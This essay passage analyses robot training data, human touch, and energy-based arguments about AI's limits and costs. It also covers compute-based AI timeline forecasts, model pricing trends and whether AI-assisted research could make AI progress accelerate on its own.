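Robots seem to learn more from varied training data than from repeated demonstrations of the same thing. Lin, Hu and colleagues found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) that robots' performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations with the same object in the same place added little. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two simple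 tasks, with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

A power law also means that the last improvements require far more data. If the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of environments, reducing it from 44%, as in the Helix test, to 4.4% would take 100 times as many homes. The exponent is only an example, but under any power law each further tenfold reduction multiplies the data needed by the same large factor.

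Robots have much less training data than language models. Reading the 7.5 trillion words used to train Llama 3.1 would take a person about 525 million hours. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, about one two-thousandth as much. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would need 90 years to record 525 million hours, while 100,000 robots would need less than a year. An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects aren't equivalent, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

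Simulation can supply much of the missing experience for running, because a simulated robot can fall millions of times without damage. It is less useful for laundry, because cloth, friction and soft contact are hard to simulate accurately. This difference could explain why robots have improved so much faster at sprinting than at housework. Robots can also share what they learn, and Burden and colleagues expect this advantage over animals to speed up progress.

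But a shortage of hours can't fully explain why robots are worse than people with their hands. A 14-year-old has been awake for about 82,000 hours, less than a third of Generalist AI's total, yet no robot is as good with its hands. People learn more from each hour and may also get better information from it.

### Touch and hands

Much of that information comes from touch. Burden and colleagues report that people have about 200,000 touch receptors, and about 50,000 stretch receptors in their muscles. Their supplement lists a tenth of each number, but one hand alone has about 17,000 touch receptors, so the larger figure for touch is more plausible. Robots usually have fewer than 100 sensors for tracking their own movements, about one for each joint.

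Individual electronic sensors can detect much smaller deformations than skin can, but it is hard to fit thousands of them into a soft surface, wire them up and keep them working after repeated knocks. A camera can partly replace them, but it can't see the underside of a cup in the robot's hand or feel the cup begin to slip.

The shape of the hand also matters. *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp*, a 2017 review, suggests that animals owe their versatility to the complicated anatomy and nerve signals that engineers usually try to avoid. Soft fingertips, for example, mould themselves around a key and hold it steady without any computation, while a hard gripper must be positioned exactly.

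Remote control can separate these explanations, because it replaces the robot's decisions with a person's while leaving its body unchanged. Operators can fold shirts and load dishwashers by looking through a robot's cameras, often without feeling anything it touches, and developers train their models on recordings of this. So a robot's hands and cameras are already good enough for these tasks, and an autonomous robot lacks the operator's skill. However, the same operators would be much faster with their own hands, and better software alone probably can't remove that difference.

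## Arguments from efficiency to the limits of AI capability

Writers have drawn very different conclusions about the future of AI from the brain's 20-watt power use. Some conclude that machines will never match people, while others estimate when they will. Jacob Cannell expects progress to slow soon after machines match people, while more hopeful writers take the brain as proof that AI can become far cheaper to run. All of these arguments infer ability or cost from efficiency, and most of their mistakes occur in that inference.

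### Energy as a barrier to human-level machines

1. A machine as intelligent as a person must do about as much computation as a brain.
2. Computers use vastly more energy than brains for the same computation.
3. Nobody can supply that much energy.
4. So nobody can build such a machine with present technology.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make a strong version of this argument. They base the second premise on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they estimate that simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts. They put a real brain at 12 watts and say the simulation would use 9 × 10^8 times as much power,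 although 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only about 2 × 10^8. They then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real tissue, and get 2.7 × 10^13.

Their formula for the power that a superintelligence would need is

E = E_brain × f × G × s

where f is the efficiency gap, G is the number of brains the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s to 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. For a single brain, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. For all eight billion people, it is 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

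However, f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's chemistry, and a machine may not need to simulate that chemistry to think. The same method would imply that a brain could never match an accelerator. Suppose an accelerator draws 1,000 watts and does 10^15 operations a second. If a person reproduced one second of the accelerator's work with pencil and paper, taking a minute over each operation, their brain would use about 10^15 times as much energy as the accelerator did.

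Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure and that a less literal imitation might use a thousandth of the energy. But they insist that it would need the same amount of computation, including the chemical processes inside each neuron. Nobody has shown that thought depends on all of this computation. The one-second simulation took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, enough for a 100-billion-parameter language model to write 200 million tokens. Stiefel and Coggan reasonably don't count success in limited domains, such as writing, as human-level intelligence, but they would still have to show that the remaining abilities take trillions of times more energy.

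In the earlier comparison, the brain performed between a few times and a few thousand times as many operations per joule as working AI hardware. With f at 1,000, the formula gives 36 kilowatts for a machine with three times the capacity of one brain, about what two and a half Blackwell servers use.

### The cost of electricity and the number of machines

Byrnes's earlier comparison of electricity costs with the minimum wage counters the energy argument even if machines are very inefficient. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

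The chips would cost more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts is enough for about 11 B200 accelerators and their servers. If each cost $40,000 and lasted five years, the hardware would add about $10 an hour. The total, including electricity, would be about $12 an hour, which is still less than many people earn.

Energy does limit how many of these machines people could run. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, which averaged about 3.2 terawatts.

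| Power as a multiple of a brain's | Power per machine | Electricity per hour | Power for a billion machines | Machines that 47 GW could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 W | $0.002 | 20 GW | 2.4 billion |
| 100 | 2 kW | $0.20 | 2 TW | 24 million |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | $2 | 20 TW | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 | 200 kW | $20 | 200 TW | 240,000 |

At 20 kilowatts each, a billion machines would need 20 terawatts, more than six times the world's electricity use. The electricity used by all data centres in 2024 could have powered 2.4 million such machines, less than a thousandth of the world's workforce. So the limit on electricity would prevent machines from replacing most workers long before it prevented anyone from building a machine as able as a person. The same applies to the formula above, where surpassing all of humanity threefold would take 290 terawatts if f were 1,000.

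Existing software agents seem to need far less than 20 kilowatts. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes that an eight-hour day's work takes about 10 million tokens, though an earlier version assumed 140 million. At 0.2 joules per token, 10 million tokens take 0.56 kilowatt-hours, an average of 70 watts over the eight hours. A billion agents working 250 days a year would then use about 140 terawatt-hours, a third of what data centres used in 2024. At 140 million tokens a day, they would use almost five times what data centres used that year. Both estimates apply only if the models can do the work, and for many jobs they can't yet.

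AI's current electricity use is comparatively small. According to *AI Electricity use* (2026), OpenAI spends about $8 billion a year on answering queries. If a quarter of that pays for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the company uses 20 terawatt-hours a year, or less than 0.1% of the world's total. The article argues that demand would stay small even at high but plausible growth rates, though it calls the growth needed to justify AI companies' valuations "staggering".

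How fast companies can build data centres may constrain AI before any fixed ceiling does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Forecasts based on the brain's computation

Some forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AI will match people.

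1. A brain performs a certain number of operations per second.
2. A machine with that much computing power will be able to do what a brain does.
3. The falling price of computing shows when such a machine will be affordable.
4. So AI will match people at about that time.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching a human brain would take about 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach human level by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 operations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, and a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029.

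The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but no machine was close to human level in 2010. Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. A V100 accelerator did about 10^14 operations a second and cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, so $1,000 bought a thousandth of the computing power he had predicted. His date for human-level conversation is three years away.

Moravec's forecast failed partly because a computer also needs the right software. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed for this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by estimating how much computation it would take to train a machine. Her low "anchor" was 10^24 operations, which is what a brain does in its first 32 years at 10^15 operations a second, the rate that Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match a brain. Her high anchor, 10^41, covered all the computation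 done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Combining the anchors gave a 50% chance by about 2050 of AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Yudkowsky criticised all three forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use both energy and operations differently from brains, so the brain's number of operations needn't be a better guide than its power consumption. A new algorithm could also cut the computation required by several powers of ten. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued Cotra's framework mainly for setting rough bounds, which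 don't require a precise date.

Six years of evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky on the dates. If Grok 4 was trained as efficiently as Llama 3.1, the estimate of its training energy implies about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 times the low anchor. Yet no AI trained at that scale can do everything a person can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". But the best models already do work that takes experts many hours, and they were trained with a tiny fraction of the high anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day.

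Cotra's assumption about algorithms was also too cautious. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, about a fivefold reduction in six years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year, about a 700-fold reduction in six years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date to about 2040 because progress had been faster than she expected.

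The forecasters correctly predicted that more computing power would keep producing more capable machines. But Cotra's anchors span 17 powers of ten, so they are compatible with almost any date this century for transformative AI.

### Cannell's argument that progress will slow

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* draws a conclusion about what happens after machines reach human level.

1. The brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency.
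2. Machines will match people only when hardware is about as efficient as the brain.
3. Hardware will then have little room left to improve.
4. Progress beyond human level will depend mainly on better hardware.
5. So that progress will be slow.

Cannell reasons that if the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after it matched the brain. Machines that helped with the research might greatly shorten that period.

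The second premise is doubtful even if the first holds for conventional computers, which is uncertain given the earlier criticism of Cannell's wire model. A commenter under Cannell's post compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on few calories. An aircraft uses far more energy, but fuel is cheap, and it gets passengers from New York to London faster than any bird could. Similarly, a machine could use 1,000 times a brain's power and still do profitable work. Cannell replied that energy costs would still matter when AI competed with cheap labour. But in another discussion he wrote that AI would overtake people through scale, speed and power rather than energy efficiency, which concedes most of the commenter's point.

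Byrnes questioned the fourth premise, because a better algorithm can make a machine more capable on the same chips. Cannell agreed that a lack of knowledge about algorithms was holding AI back, and thought that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized network on about 1,000 GPUs. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds every year, better algorithms alone would cut it a hundredfold in about four years. Another commenter cited the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain presumably used no more energy than anyone else's. Cannell doubted that von Neumann was several powers of ten more productive than other people, but even a much smaller difference would show that people with similar brains can have very different abilities.

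Cannell's conclusion gets better support from evidence that good algorithms depend on large amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training computation T:

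C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Making only the algorithm ten times better leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough computation to use it. Raising both tenfold takes C to 10,000. If this is roughly how AI works, progress would stall soon after computing power stopped growing. But companies can still get more computing power by buying more chips, even less efficient ones, so the supply of chips and electricity would matter more than how close each chip is to a physical limit.

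### The brain as proof that AI can become cheaper

1. A brain provides all of a person's abilities on 20 watts.
2. Engineers can in principle achieve whatever evolution has achieved.
3. Machines now need far more energy for the same abilities.
4. So AI could become far cheaper to run.

Chiel and colleagues support the third premise by noting that the largest supercomputer uses more than a million times as much power as a brain and still doesn't approximate human intelligence. But a machine that large can serve many people at once. A language model already uses less energy to write a page of text than a human writer's brain does, so the brain's efficiency isn't evidence that the task can be done with even less energy. The premise is more convincing for skills such as a bee's navigation, where animals do more than machines with far less power.

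Computers also use far more energy than the Landauer limit, a billion times more according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, so physics allows large gains in efficiency. But the brain saves energy partly by working slowly and storing memory where it computes, and data centres have reasons not to do either.

The argument therefore shows that large savings are possible for some tasks, but not when they will arrive. Measured trends are a better guide to timing. By Nvidia's figures, 8-bit operations per joule rose by a factor of 2.7 from Blackwell to Rubin. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model size and how much of the training process each estimate covers. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or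 about 2.5 times a year. The algorithmic figures concern training, but a smaller model with the same abilities also takes less computation to run.

Prices show how much of this reaches users, though they also depend on profit margins and the cost of chips. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5. That is 20% less than for Opus 5, but Anthropic says that a typical job costs 40% less because the new model also needs fewer tokens. If every price fell by 20%, the model would have to use 25% fewer tokens to reach that saving.

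For agents, the discount on text that the system has already processed can matter even more. Anthropic cut the price of rereading such text from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. Suppose the earlier agent, which handles 5,000 new tokens in each of 100 steps, writes 500 of them per step and rereads its whole history every time. It then rereads about 25 million tokens in total. The job costs about $16.40 at Opus 5's prices and about $8.20 at Opus 5.5's, for the same number of tokens.

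The price per task can also fall while the price per token stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes a model that has the same token prices as its predecessor but cost up to 30% less per task in the company's own tests. Long reasoning can raise the price per task even when tokens get cheaper. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model writes 100 times as many before it answers, each answer costs ten times as much. The higher price may still be worth paying if the longer reasoning solves a problem that the cheaper answer got wrong.

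### AI's contribution to its own progress

AI may speed up these trends by helping to design its successors. A better model could help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce an even better model. If this loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate without more researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. For a 1% efficiency gain to cause another 1% gain, each point on the index must therefore make research about 15% more productive (0.065 × 15% is about 1%).

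Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives 9% per point. Each 1% gain in efficiency would then cause a further gain of about 0.6%, followed by 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The loop would make progress faster but wouldn't keep accelerating it. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. If Claude made the engineers twice as productive, the gain per point would be about 4%.

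However, the result is sensitive to the inputs. The table shows how the 15% threshold changes across their range of estimates for algorithmic progress, with the growth of research effort kept the same.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
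| First stage of training, overall | 3 times | 15% |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

At the highest rate, 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

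The recent gain per point could also be higher than the 9% average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic has a more direct measure, because it can observe its own pace of development. Its system card for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI. In July, Anthropic had also concluded that Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI could still have sped up development by 1.5 times, say, or doubled its pace for too short a time to count. These findings also concern the current pace of development, whereas the 15% threshold concerns whether it will keep getting faster.

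Anthropic has an interest in the answer, so outside checks are valuable. It says that external testing agreed with its conclusion. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, could stop producing gains. If AI can improve the efficiency of only half of the computation used in training, overall efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. AI may also improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, while remaining poor at choosing which research to pursue. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time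 in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving too, though the data come from one company's test of its own model.

Experiments also take chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company gets new ideas faster than it can test them, a better model adds little until the company has more hardware. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending goes to running their own models, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are to that point.
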